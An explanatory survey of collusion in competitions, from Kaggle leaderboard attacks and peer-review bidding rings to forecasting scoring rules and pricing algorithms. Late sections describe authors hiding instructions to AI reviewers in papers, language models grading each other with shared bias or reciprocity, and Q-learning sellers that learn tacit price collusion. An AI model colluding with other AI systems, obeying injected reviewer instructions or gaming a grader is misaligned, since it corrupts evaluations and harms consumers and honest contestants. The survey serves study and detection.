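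Two strangers therefore also have good reason to avoid a large confrontation, much as West Germany and Austria had reason to protect a 1–0 score in 1982. Caution is more suspicious when it avoids no risk, as when a player who cannot lose the hand and acts last gives up possible winnings by not betting. One such choice could be a mistake, but repeating it against the same opponent is harder to excuse. Online poker sites can search for these patterns automatically because they record every player's cards.

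### Teaming and outside information in esports

In a battle royale game, dozens of players land on the same map and fight until one player or team is left. Players in solo events can't see most of their rivals' positions, so two who share what they see can avoid ambushes and attack outsiders together. They can also avoid attacking each other, a form of soft play. If eliminations earn points, one can let the other score them, as the helper programs did. In 2019 Epic Games, the developer of *Fortnite*, suspended two players for 14 days for teaming up in the solo qualifiers for its World Cup.

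Two players who hide near each other without fighting may simply both prefer to wait. Repeated signals, or a player who ignores an undefended rival and then helps them, are better evidence of teaming.

In September 2020 the Esports Integrity Commission, an independent body that investigates cheating, sanctioned 37 *Counter-Strike* coaches over a bug that let them watch parts of the map their teams could not see. Coaches are supposed to help their teams, so the offence resembles a secret code in bridge more than a truce between rivals. A recording of the coach's view can prove that the coach could see hidden positions, but proving that the players received the information takes further evidence, such as voice recordings or repeated reactions to opponents they could not have seen or heard.

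## Sharing answers and submissions in machine-learning contests

Contestants in a machine-learning contest build models, which are programs that learn from examples to make predictions. The organiser ranks the contestants by how well their models predict a set of correct answers hidden from everyone else. Contestants can collude by sharing answers or working code with each other. They can also use several accounts to learn more about the hidden answers than they could with one.

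### How a Kaggle contest works

Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that has hosted contests since 2010, gives contestants a training set with the correct answers and a test set, or holdout set, without them. Contestants upload their predictions for the test set. Kaggle scores some of these immediately and shows the result on a public leaderboard. The rest determine the private leaderboard, which Kaggle reveals at the end and uses to award the prizes. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains that Kaggle does not tell contestants which test items count toward which leaderboard. In some contests Kaggle also withholds most of the test data, and substitutes the real test set only when a contestant submits.

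The private leaderboard guards against overfitting, or fitting a model to chance patterns in one dataset that do not recur in others. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest with almost 2,000 participants that used data from the search for the Higgs boson. Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard after semi-automatically adjusting its settings to raise its public score, but finished eighth on the private one.

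Contests limit submissions, for example to five per team per day in a 2026 Kaggle contest run by Pokémon. The rules of a Kaggle contest sponsored by the trading firm Optiver, as reproduced by HeroX, allow one account per person and prohibit teams from privately sharing code or data with each other. Contestants may share code under these rules if they make it available to everyone on the forums.

Teams may merge before a deadline. According to the tutoring company Aralia, the merged team must not exceed a maximum size, its members' combined submissions must be within the limit, and it gets no more submissions per day than one person. Merging therefore lets members combine their skills but not their submission allowances, whereas colluders who stay separate can keep all their allowances and leaderboard places.

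### Who knows about a leak

Packt's *Handling leakage* defines leakage as information available during training that would not be available when the model makes real predictions. For instance, a model meant to predict who will develop a disease might learn from records of the drugs used to treat it. The leak raises the score but makes the model useless to the sponsor.

Contestants collude when one privately passes a leak to another who should be competing independently. A contestant who exploits a leak alone is not colluding. If someone posts the leak on a public forum, the scores become less meaningful, but every contestant can use it.

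Kaggle's best-known cheating case involved a single team, which counts as one contestant, so it was not collusion. In April 2019 the Malaysian pet adoption site PetFinder.my (2019) congratulated the winners of a 2,000-team contest to predict pet adoptions. In January 2020 Kaggle disqualified the winning team, Bestpetting, for "fraudulently obtaining and obscuring test set data", as Vice put it. The software company DataRobot explains that the team had scraped the site to find out which animals in the hidden test set had been adopted, then encoded the answers in its data. The problem came to light when PetFinder.my tried to use the winning model, and a Kaggle user, Benjamin Minixhofer, worked out how the team had cheated.

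Private sharing is harder to prove. In *Rules and submissions*, a post on the forum of the contest host DrivenData, a contestant complained that different teams had submitted entries with identical scores, within 26 minutes of each other in one case and about three minutes in another. The contestant thought this was extremely unlikely to happen by chance. That is reasonable if the teams built their models independently, but two teams that ran the same public code would also get the same score without breaking any rule. The post's other example, "Thakshi" and "thakshi2345", whose scores were nearly equal, looks more like one person with two accounts.

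### What ten accounts can learn from a leaderboard

Contestants with separate accounts can work together to raise a public score even if none of them has a useful model. Blum and Hardt (2015) show how to do this in *The Ladder*, using what they call a boosting attack. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, uses a slightly different version that is easier to calculate.

Suppose the public leaderboard covers *n* yes-or-no questions and a contestant submits random answers. About half will be right, but the number of correct answers typically varies by around √*n*/2 in either direction. If a submission scores below half, the contestant reverses all its answers. The submissions' average accuracy on these questions is then slightly above half, at about 1/2 + 0.4/√*n*.

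The contestant repeats this *k* times and takes the majority answer to each question. The correct answer's expected lead in the vote grows in proportion to *k*, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √*k*, so the majority is right more often as *k* increases. If *k* is much smaller than *n*, the final public score is about

1/2 + 0.32√(*k*/*n*).

With 1,000 submissions and 1,000 questions, the formula gives 0.82, although it is less accurate when *k* is that large. Zheng's simulation reached about 0.8.

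Blum and Hardt tested their version on 12,000 questions, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The table applies the calculation to a contest of the same size, with five submissions allowed a day for 20 days.

| | Submissions | Public score | Expected private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One account** | 100 | 55% | 50% |
| **Ten accounts** | 1,000 | 66% | 50% |

The gain grows with the square root of the number of accounts, so ten accounts gain about three times as much as one. Ten people who pool their results do as well as one person with ten accounts.

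The private score stays at 50% because a submission that happens to do well on the public questions is no more likely to be right on the private ones. Reversing answers and taking a vote therefore improve only the public score. The attacker does not need to know which questions are public, since the vote improves the answers to those and leaves the rest random.

Contestants may still have reasons to inflate a public score. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) suggests that they may want to discourage rivals from making a final submission. They may also work out the public answers and add them to their training data, which can improve the private score by giving the model more real examples to learn from.

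More accounts also give a contestant more chances to get lucky on the private leaderboard. Kaggle contestants typically choose two final entries, according to the publisher Packt, so someone with ten accounts can have 20. Suppose every entry has a long-run accuracy of 80% and the private leaderboard has 8,000 questions. If the entries' errors were independent, the best of two would score about 0.25 percentage points above 80% on average, and the best of 20 about 0.8 points above. Real entries tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit. But small differences can matter. In a Kaggle contest on photo quality that Blum and Hardt analysed, the top entry on the public leaderboard was significantly better on the private data than only two of the next nine.

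### The mergers that decided the Netflix Prize

Combining good models can improve the private score much more reliably than combining random guesses. If two models are equally accurate and their errors have correlation *ρ*, averaging their predictions multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + *ρ*)/2. Even at a correlation of 0.98, averaging reduces the root mean squared error by 0.5%.

That was a valuable gain in the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009. Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to predict customers' ratings with an error 10% lower than its own system's, and a smaller annual prize for an improvement of at least 1%. Teams saw their scores on about 1.4 million ratings, and Netflix used another 1.4 million to choose the winner.

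Teams could merge openly, and the top two finishers were both formed by mergers. In June 2009 BellKor in BigChaos, already a merged team, joined with Pragmatic Theory to form BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and reached an improvement of 10.05%. Other teams then had 30 days to respond. Several leading competitors merged into The Ensemble, which finished first on the leaderboard with 10.10%, against 10.09% for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. The two teams tied on the hidden ratings, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

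The rules allowed these mergers, and the result was still a good measure of what Netflix wanted, the most accurate predictions. It was a poorer measure of how the original teams compared, because a team's position depended partly on whom it joined. If the same teams had kept separate entries and exchanged predictions without telling Netflix or their rivals, they would have had a similar advantage.

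Netflix was less strict than Kaggle about competing under more than one name. In the last hour of the 2007 annual contest, the leading team, BellKor, took first place with an entry under another name, "KorBell". Kaggle's rules forbid a second account of this kind.

### Restricting what the leaderboard reveals

Someone with two accounts can work out the answers even if a contest publishes only ranks. Zheng assumes that each account is ranked by its best score so far. Account A submits random answers, and account B submits the same answers with one changed. Whichever ranks higher has the right answer to that question. The lower-ranked account then submits the better set with a different answer changed, and moves ahead only if the change is correct. By repeating this step, the two accounts can find every public answer with about one submission per question.

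Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm instead shows a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the same account's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Random guesses soon stop beating the previous best by that margin, so contestants learn almost nothing from most submissions in a boosting attack.

On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack creates an error of at least the order of √(*k*/*n*). With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

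(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3),

which grows very slowly with the number of submissions, *k*. In the simulated attack on 4,000 questions, the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from luck, while the ordinary leaderboard became steadily less accurate.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from the photo contest, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. Among the top ten, two entries swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed places on the public one. This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest ranking. It is weaker evidence that the Ladder protects against real colluders, because the contest had little overfitting to begin with.

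The guarantee also assumes one account per team. Zheng proves a limit on the error that grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so ten accounts make the limit about 2.2 times as large. If every submission comes from a new account, the Ladder works like an ordinary leaderboard, because each account's first score is always shown. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that compares each entry with the scores already on the leaderboard, whoever submitted them.

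The self-adjusting version has another weakness, which is that its margin shrinks when two submissions are similar. Zheng starts with equal numbers of yes and no answers, then changes one yes to no and one no to yes in every new submission. Because these submissions differ on only two questions, the margin falls to about 1.4 questions, and a swap that corrects both answers is enough to reveal a new score. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* also found that contestants could severely overfit the Ladder when the test set was small.

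Overfitting seems less common in practice than these attacks might suggest. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final results in 120 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise finds that public and private scores generally move together, though both vary a lot. These findings ease concerns about the use of public leaderboards but not about private sharing, because when one team gives another a good model, the recipient's public and private scores both rise and no gap appears between them.

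### Answers that identify their source

An organiser can detect some copying by giving contestants different versions of the same problem. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, by Burket, Chapman and colleagues, describes the use of this method in picoCTF 2014, a 12-day computer security contest for American school students. Teams solved puzzles to find a piece of text called a flag, which they submitted for points. For ten of the 66 puzzles, the organisers generated 100 versions of each, with different flags, and assigned them to teams at random. If a team submitted a flag that was wrong for its own version but right for another, the team had probably copied it. The method missed copying between two teams with the same version, which would be about one case in 100.

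The 3,185 eligible teams submitted 127,412 flags for these puzzles, and 1,081 of them, or 0.8%, belonged to another version of the puzzle. That percentage understates copying, because teams could guess without limit and only 16,604 of the flags were correct. Counting a team's repeated attempts on the same puzzle once leaves 530 cases, about one for every 31 correct answers. These cases involved 460 teams, 14% of the total, none of which won prize money.

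Burket and colleagues traced the likely source in three-quarters of the cases. Some flags had been posted publicly. On 1 November a player posted a YouTube video showing the flag for one puzzle, and the number of teams wrongly submitting it rose sharply. For another puzzle, 47 of the 56 cases involved a flag posted on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Teams that copied these flags broke the rules but did not need a partner in the contest.

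In 71% of the traced cases, another team at the same school had submitted the flag as its own correct answer. A third of these copies came within minutes of the original, which suggests that students were sharing answers in class. One puzzle's answers were the titles of Disney songs. The decoded message ran the words together, but copied answers were four times as likely as others to contain spaces, as if someone had said the title aloud. By contrast, an easy puzzle whose flag was a string of more than 40 characters had only three cases.

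Even a match within a school does not prove collusion. A student might overhear an answer, and some students had found a flag with their class team and used it again after joining another team. Most of the teams could also do the work, since in 68% of the cases the team later solved its own version.

Giving teams different versions of a puzzle does not stop them from sharing the method, and it can make a contest less fair. In one puzzle, students had to decrypt a message, but one of the 100 versions used a key of zero, which left the message unencrypted. In another puzzle, a grading error rejected correct flags in about one version in 13 until the organisers fixed it half an hour into the contest.

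### Contests that admit AI agents

AI agents can now produce entries much faster than contestants are allowed to submit them. For *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, Clark tested agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on past DrivenData contests. OpenAI's agent, running the GPT-5.2 Codex model, generated 62 different submissions for an audio contest in less than 24 hours. At five a day, submitting them all would take more than 12 days. *LLM Agents Help Win Kaggle Competition with 600K Lines of Code* (Coleman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a team used three language models to run 850 experiments and won a Kaggle contest with a combination of 150 models.

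This makes extra accounts more tempting, because contestants then have more ideas than they can get feedback on. Clark's agents often picked the wrong version as their final entry. In the audio contest, Anthropic's agent chose a version that would have placed 33rd out of 37, although an earlier one would have placed 19th. A few more leaderboard scores could have revealed the mistake.

AI agents also make similar entries weaker evidence of collusion. In 2026 NVIDIA released a plugin that lets agents study leading teams' write-ups, reproduce public code and submit entries to Kaggle. Two contestants who use the same tool and model might produce nearly identical work without communicating.

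Under the 2026 *Code of Conduct & Rules* of ML Marathon, a contest run on Kaggle, contestants are expected to use coding agents but must check the output and disclose their tools. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence ranked AI models separately from human contestants in 2026. Its *AI Model Track* limited each organisation to three models, which also restricts how many potential partners one owner can enter.

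Kaggle has also begun to test agents directly. Ishihara (2026), in *Agent 時代の Kaggle 展望*, quotes Kaggle's Meg Risdal as wanting "competitions, but for models and agents". In Kaggle's 2026 exam for agents, each agent registers under its own identity and its results are public, according to the instructions reproduced by SkillsMP. Public results make repeated patterns easier to find, but a separate identity does not show that an agent has a separate owner.

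Kaggle staff have argued that contests offer a model for testing AI more generally. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) consider leakage and contamination the most important and difficult problems in evaluating generative AI, and point to the measures contests have developed against cheating.

Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, combined several of these measures. Teams had to register by email with each member's name, affiliation and accounts, and nobody could join more than one team, which made extra accounts harder to obtain. Teams submitted code, which the organisers ran on data they had never released, so contestants could not look up the test items. But the organisers still returned a result for every submission, so separate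 teams could have pooled what they learned.

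## Contestants who grade each other or forecast together

Contestants who collude in a machine-learning contest need something worth sharing, such as a good model or a leaked answer. Forecasters can profit from a partner just by disagreeing with them, and contestants who vote on each other only have to trade votes.

### Forecasters who report their average

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster acting alone expects to earn the most by reporting honestly. The best-known example is the quadratic rule. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of *p* earns 1 − (1 − *p*)² dollars if it happens and 1 − *p*² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *b* but reports *p* expects to earn (*p* − *b*)² dollars less than by reporting *b*.

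Suppose one forecaster believes the probability is 0.4 and another believes it is 0.8. The table compares what they earn by reporting honestly with what they earn if both report 0.6.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report of 0.4 | $0.64 | $0.84 |
| Honest report of 0.8 | $0.96 | $0.36 |
| **Honest total** | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| **Total if both report 0.6** | $1.68 | $1.28 |

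They gain 8 cents whatever happens. For any two beliefs *a* and *b* with average *m*,

(1 − *a*)² + (1 − *b*)² = 2(1 − *m*)² + (*a* − *b*)²/2,

and the same holds with *a*, *b* and *m* in place of 1 − *a*, 1 − *b* and 1 − *m*. The left side is what the honest pair loses to errors if the event happens, and 2(1 − *m*)² is what they lose if both report the average. The gain is therefore half the squared difference between their beliefs. It arises because the rule squares errors, so one large error costs more than two moderate ones.

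The partners still need a side payment, because the result determines which of them benefits. If the event happens, the first forecaster earns 20 cents more than by reporting honestly, and the second earns 12 cents less. If the first then pays the second 16 cents, each ends up 4 cents ahead. If the event does not happen, the second must pay the first 24 cents.

The statistician Simon French pointed out this problem with the quadratic rule in the 1980s. Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that every strictly proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events has the same problem. They call the guaranteed gain arbitrage. The forecasters need not know that they are colluding. A website could profit without knowing anything about the event by collecting their forecasts, submitting the average instead, paying each forecaster what their own forecast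 would have earned, and keeping the difference.

An organiser can avoid paying for the partners' gain by giving each forecaster their score minus the whole group's average, so that the payments add up to zero. The gain then comes from the other forecasters. In a group of ten, the pair above would still gain 6.4 cents.

The harm to the organiser depends on what the forecasts are for. If the organiser only wants a simple average, two partners who both report the average of their own forecasts do not change it. But they hide their disagreement and make it impossible to tell which of them is the better forecaster. They may also change the organiser's average by agreeing on a different number, because any shared report between about 0.56 and 0.63 guarantees them a profit.

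### Payment rules that remove the gain

With only two forecasters, collusion is easy to prevent by paying each one their own quadratic score minus the other's. Each still does best by reporting honestly, and the payments always sum to zero, so the two have nothing to gain by colluding. With three forecasters, two can again profit at the expense of the third.

*Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) presents a rule that works for larger groups if nobody reports a probability too close to 0 or 1. Under it, a coalition's total payment depends only on the sum of its reports. Raising the sum costs the coalition money if the event does not happen, and lowering it costs money if the event does. However, Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could reach about $10 trillion with five forecasters and reports limited to between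 0.1 and 0.9. An organiser could scale the payments down, but many forecasters would then earn almost the same whatever they reported.

Freeman and colleagues also considered weaker incentives. An organiser could pay a forecaster $1 for giving the actual outcome a probability above one half, and nothing otherwise. Partners cannot profit from averaging their forecasts under this rule, but it pays the same for a forecast of 0.6 as for one of 0.9.

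Neyman and Roughgarden's *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) removed the restriction on reports. Their rule pays each of *m* forecasters their own quadratic score, minus (*m* − 1)² times the score of the others' average forecast, plus an adjustment that depends on the probability the others gave to the actual outcome. The subtraction makes a coalition's total payment depend only on its average report. The adjustment ensures that changing this average lowers the total under at least one outcome.

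This rules out a guaranteed profit, but forecasters can still collude to raise their expected profit. Suppose three forecasters all think an event has a probability of 0.5. If they all report 1, each expects to earn 1.5 more, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1. Each expects a lower score for their own forecast, but the rule subtracts four times the score of the others' average forecast, so each gains more from the others' inaccuracy than they lose from their own. Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any strictly proper rule could also prevent this kind of collusion.

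Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to remove the expected gain from collusion by pairing forecasters at random and paying each one the difference between their own score and their opponent's. The proof covers only colluding partners who are drawn against each other. In a group of four, two partners face outsiders two-thirds of the time. If their beliefs are 0.4 and 0.8, they then gain a total of 8 cents by both reporting 0.6, and they lose nothing when they face each other. Their average gain is 5.3 cents, so the rule does not prevent profitable collusion.

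### Why a single prize rewards spreading

Most forecasting contests give prizes only to the top few, which changes what partners should do. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which the first forecaster thinks has a probability of 0.2. The first forecaster could instead report slightly more than 0.9 and win whenever the event happens. The winner of Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest said that he modelled his rivals' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

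Two partners who share the prize can cover both outcomes. Suppose they both believe the probability is 0.6 and their only rival reports 0.7. If both partners report honestly, they win only if the event does not happen, which they think has a 40% chance. If one of them reports 0.71 instead, one partner wins whatever happens. They don't need to know the rival's forecast, since one can report 0 and the other 1, which guarantees one of them a perfect score. Both reports would be very poor forecasts if each partner were paid individually under the quadratic rule.

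Covering every outcome becomes impractical with more questions, since even ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. But partners can still take opposite sides on the few questions they are least sure about. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a contest with ten such questions. Forecasters who changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who were honest. Two partners who took opposite sides wouldn't have to rely on luck, because one of them would always be right on that question.

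A helper can also forecast badly on purpose. Some platforms judge forecasters by how much they beat the crowd, and Sempere and Lawsen point out that fake accounts can make the crowd less accurate. A less accurate crowd also helps rivals who answer the same questions, so the tactic works best on questions that few rivals answer.

Witkowski and colleagues propose choosing the winner by a lottery in which a forecaster's chance depends on the difference between their score and the others' average. For a single event, each of *n* forecasters has a chance of 1/*n* plus 1/*n* times this difference. A forecaster acting alone has the best chance of winning if they report honestly. The lottery also removes the reward for spreading, but partners who share the prize can again gain by averaging their forecasts. In a group of ten, the pair with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8 would raise their combined chance by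 about 0.7 percentage points. This is a much smaller problem than a guaranteed win, but the lottery will sometimes give the prize to a worse forecaster.

### Paying for agreement when nobody knows the answer

Some judgements, such as whether an essay is good, have no later outcome to check them against. Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) traces the idea to Miller and colleagues, whose original method required the organiser to know in advance how people's observations were related.

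The simplest peer-grading scheme pays two graders $1 each whenever their grades match. Suppose half the essays are good and each grader, working independently, judges 80% of them correctly. Honest graders match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so each earns 68 cents per essay on average. If they arrange beforehand to call every essay good, each earns the full dollar per essay without reading anything.

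Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, developed a rule called Correlated Agreement that resists collusion by graders who agree to give every essay the same answer. For yes-or-no judgements, it pays $1 if two graders agree on the same essay and subtracts $1 if one grader's answer on a second essay matches the other's answer on a third. The subtraction offsets the reward for agreement that would occur even if the graders had not looked at the same work.

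| Graders' strategy | Agree on the same essay | Match on different essays | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 68% | 50% | $0.18 |
| Call every essay good | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Call long essays good | 100% | 50% | $0.50 |

The rule assumes that the tasks are similar and independent of each other, and that graders treat them all the same way. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) adds that the organiser must know which pairs of answers tend to occur together. Shnayder and colleagues also give a version that estimates these pairs from reports on many tasks.

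The last row of the table shows a weakness that these assumptions hide. If half the essays are long, two graders who agree to judge by length earn almost three times as much as honest ones. The guarantee covers only what each grader learns about quality, not an obvious feature that both can see. Correlated Agreement therefore protects against empty answers that are the same for every task, but not against partners who coordinate on something easy to observe.

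### The Eurovision juries of 2022

Contestants who vote on each other can collude in simple ways. At the Eurovision Song Contest, juries of music professionals from the participating countries rank the other countries' songs, and viewers vote separately. In the second semi-final in 2022, 18 countries competed and 21 voted, according to Eurovisionworld's *Here is the proof of the Eurovision voting scandal* (2022). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which runs the contest, found irregular patterns in the jury votes of Azerbaijan, Georgia, Montenegro, Poland, Romania and San Marino.

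According to the EBU's explanation, reprinted by Wiwibloggs (2022), four of the six juries ranked the other five juries' countries as their top five. Another jury put all five in its top six, and the last put four in its top four and the fifth in its top seven. Together, the 15 remaining juries ranked five of the six countries outside the top eight, and four of them in the bottom six.

A jury that ranked its 17 rivals at random would choose five particular countries as its top five about once in 6,188 attempts. Juries don't vote at random, and several might independently like the same songs, but the other 15 juries' rankings make shared taste an unlikely explanation. Mutual support would be much weaker evidence of collusion if the entries were popular. One Wiwibloggs reader objected that Australia and Sweden had also given each other the maximum 12 points, but other juries liked those songs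 too.

The EBU's test consists of five questions: whether a jury departed from the general opinion, whether its members' votes formed a pattern, whether it followed the rules, whether other countries voted similarly and who benefited. A vote is irregular if more than two of the answers are suspicious, the contest's voting partner confirms the finding and an independent monitor acknowledges it. The questions overlap, and almost any unusual vote benefits somebody, so the number of suspicious answers doesn't measure how likely collusion is. The comparison between the six juries and the other 15 is much stronger evidence.

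The EBU replaced the six juries' votes with automatically calculated substitutes in both the semi-final and the final, but did not disqualify the songs. Two Wiwibloggs readers recalculated the semi-final with the original votes and got the same ten qualifiers.

The rankings are strong evidence of coordination and justify replacing votes, but they would not be enough to punish a particular juror. They cannot show who arranged the votes or whether every juror knew, and the EBU's statement cites no message or confession.

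### Reviewers who bid on each other's papers

Large computer-science conferences ask many of their authors to review other authors' papers. Reviewers "bid" by marking the papers they would like to review. Software assigns papers using these bids and a measure of how closely each paper matches the reviewer's own work. Colluders can bid on each other's papers and give favourable reviews to any they receive. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who described in 2021 how colluders hid conflicts of interest and sometimes bid from duplicate accounts.

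Jecmen and colleagues tested whether a conference could detect a collusion ring from reviewers' bids on papers. They added artificial colluders to two datasets, one of real bids from a 2021 conference and one of synthetic bids on real papers. In their model, which follows the formula of a large 2016 conference, a positive bid doubles the match score between a reviewer and a paper. The detection algorithms looked for groups whose members bid on each other's papers unusually often.

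The detection algorithms did poorly even when the colluders made no effort to hide. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the real ring by only 31% on average, measured as the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Colluders who bid on fewer of each other's papers could escape every algorithm and still receive 30% of the ring's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

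Collusion is hard to detect mainly because honest specialists also bid on each other's work. *CABAL* (2026), a simulation of collusive bidding, concludes that reciprocal bids are not sufficient evidence of collusion. It suggests checking whether suspicious bids lead to reciprocal assignments, and then to reviews that differ consistently from those of other reviewers. This is a sensible way to choose cases to investigate, but such reviews could also be honest, since two specialists might value work that outsiders underrate. Jecmen and colleagues' results are also limited because nobody has reliable data on how real rings bid.

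Colluders no longer need to know each other. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts in which reviewers invite strangers to exchange bids and high scores. Such a deal should collapse, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because each reviewer would prefer to receive the favour without returning it. Once a reviewer is assigned a partner's paper, writing a dishonest review takes effort and risks punishment, while the reviewer's own paper depends on what the partner writes.

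Xing and Brian argue that the deals work because of repeated contact. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, conferences have deadlines every few months, and the groups remember who kept their promises. The posts are direct evidence that people seek these deals, but they don't show how many are completed.

In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, a two-person deal raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Colluders displaced 70 honest papers but hardly changed the average quality of accepted papers, so a conference could not notice the harm from its overall statistics. No detector Xing and Brian tried had an F1 score above 0.322 against well-disguised colluders. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

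Preventing colluders from being assigned each other's papers is therefore more promising than detecting their bids. A conference can forbid two authors from reviewing each other, as the AI conference AAAI did in 2021, but three colluders can avoid this by reviewing in a circle. It can also limit the probability that any reviewer gets a particular paper, which makes colluders less likely to be assigned each other's work. Xing and Brian point out that this also makes it harder for colluders to trust each other, because they can't tell whether a partner who did not get the paper bid for it. The limit makes the match between reviewers and papers worse, by 5% to 15% according to earlier work they cite.

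Conferences also punish colluders. After a leak revealed the identities of authors and reviewers, the organisers of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, announced that they were rejecting, without review, papers by authors or reviewers who attempted to collude. Such attempts can leave messages, which are better evidence of collusion than a pattern of bids.

### When AI models grade each other

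Xing and Brian cite estimates that 15% to 21% of peer reviews at recent leading conferences show signs of language model use. They argue that this makes collusion easier to sustain, because a convincing dishonest review takes less effort to write. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which is not collusion if they act alone.

An evaluator can also have models grade each other's answers and then rank the models by those grades. Suppose models A, B and C all give answers that deserve 7 out of 10, and each model's score is the average of the grades from the other two. A and B both write in bullet points and give an extra point to any answer that uses them. They score 7.5 each and C scores 7. If A and B had agreed to give each other an extra point, the scores would have been the same as these.

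Two models that both give extra points for bullet points share a bias, which they might have acquired from similar training data. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own answers. An evaluator can exclude the grades that models give themselves, but a model may still favour a close relative whose answers resemble its own. Both biases can distort a ranking as badly as collusion, but neither requires one model to respond to another or to expect anything in return.

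Changing the answers and the incentives separately can help tell these explanations apart. If A also gives the extra point to an unrelated model that writes in bullet points, shared taste is the simpler explanation, although A might have mistaken that model for its partner. If A is generous to B only when B will grade A in return, reciprocity is more likely. Agreement between the grades cannot distinguish the two, because graders can agree without planning to, for example if they both judge essays by length.

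## Collusion that algorithms learn without communicating

In several experiments, simple learning programs acting as sellers in a simulated market ended up charging well above the competitive benchmark, the price expected when each seller does the best it can in a single round. Nobody had told them to collude, and they had no way to send messages, but they responded to each other because each saw the other's price before setting its next one. Two AI graders with the same bias, by contrast, can raise each other's scores without either responding to the other. Researchers disagree about whether the pricing programs learn to collude or merely fail to learn to compete.

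### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two programs sell similar products that each cost $1 to make. The competitive price is about $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge about $1.92. In each period, both programs choose at the same time from 15 prices, which run from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

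The programs use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each one observes its own profit and the two prices from the previous period, but it starts with no knowledge of the demand for the products. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices. For each pair, the program estimates how much it would earn in the long run from each of the 15 prices it could charge next, which makes 3,375 estimates in all. Suppose the program charges price *a* after price pair *s*, earns a profit of *π*, and the new price pair is *s′*. It then changes a single estimate:

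new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × the highest *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)].

The learning rate *α* sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and *δ* is again the weight on future profit. In the main experiment they are 0.15 and 0.95. If the old estimate is 6, the profit is 0.34 and the best estimate for the new price pair is 6.6, the term in brackets is 6.61 and the new estimate is about 6.09.

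In each period, a program either charges the price with the highest estimate or picks one at random to gather information. The probability of a random choice falls over time, from about 67% after 100,000 periods to 2% after a million. A session ends once 100,000 periods pass without either program changing its preferred price for any of the 225 pairs.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain,

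Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ),

where *π* is the average profit per seller at the end, *π*ᴺ is the competitive profit and *π*ᴹ is the monopoly profit. A gain of 0 means full competition and a gain of 1 means perfect collusion. The average over 1,000 sessions was 0.85. It stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning and exploration settings, and it was still 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

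The gain fell to 0.16 when *δ* was reduced to 0.35, and was also small when the programs had no access to past prices. Both results fit the theory of tacit collusion, in which sellers must care about future profits and be able to punish a price cut.

### The forced price cut

To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues overrode one seller for a single period, making it charge the price that would earn it the most right away. The other seller kept following the strategy it had learned, and the first returned to its own strategy in the next period.

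The rival responded by cutting its price. If both had been charging $1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about $1.54. The first seller also kept its price low, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of sessions, the first seller lost more during this price war than it had gained from the initial cut.

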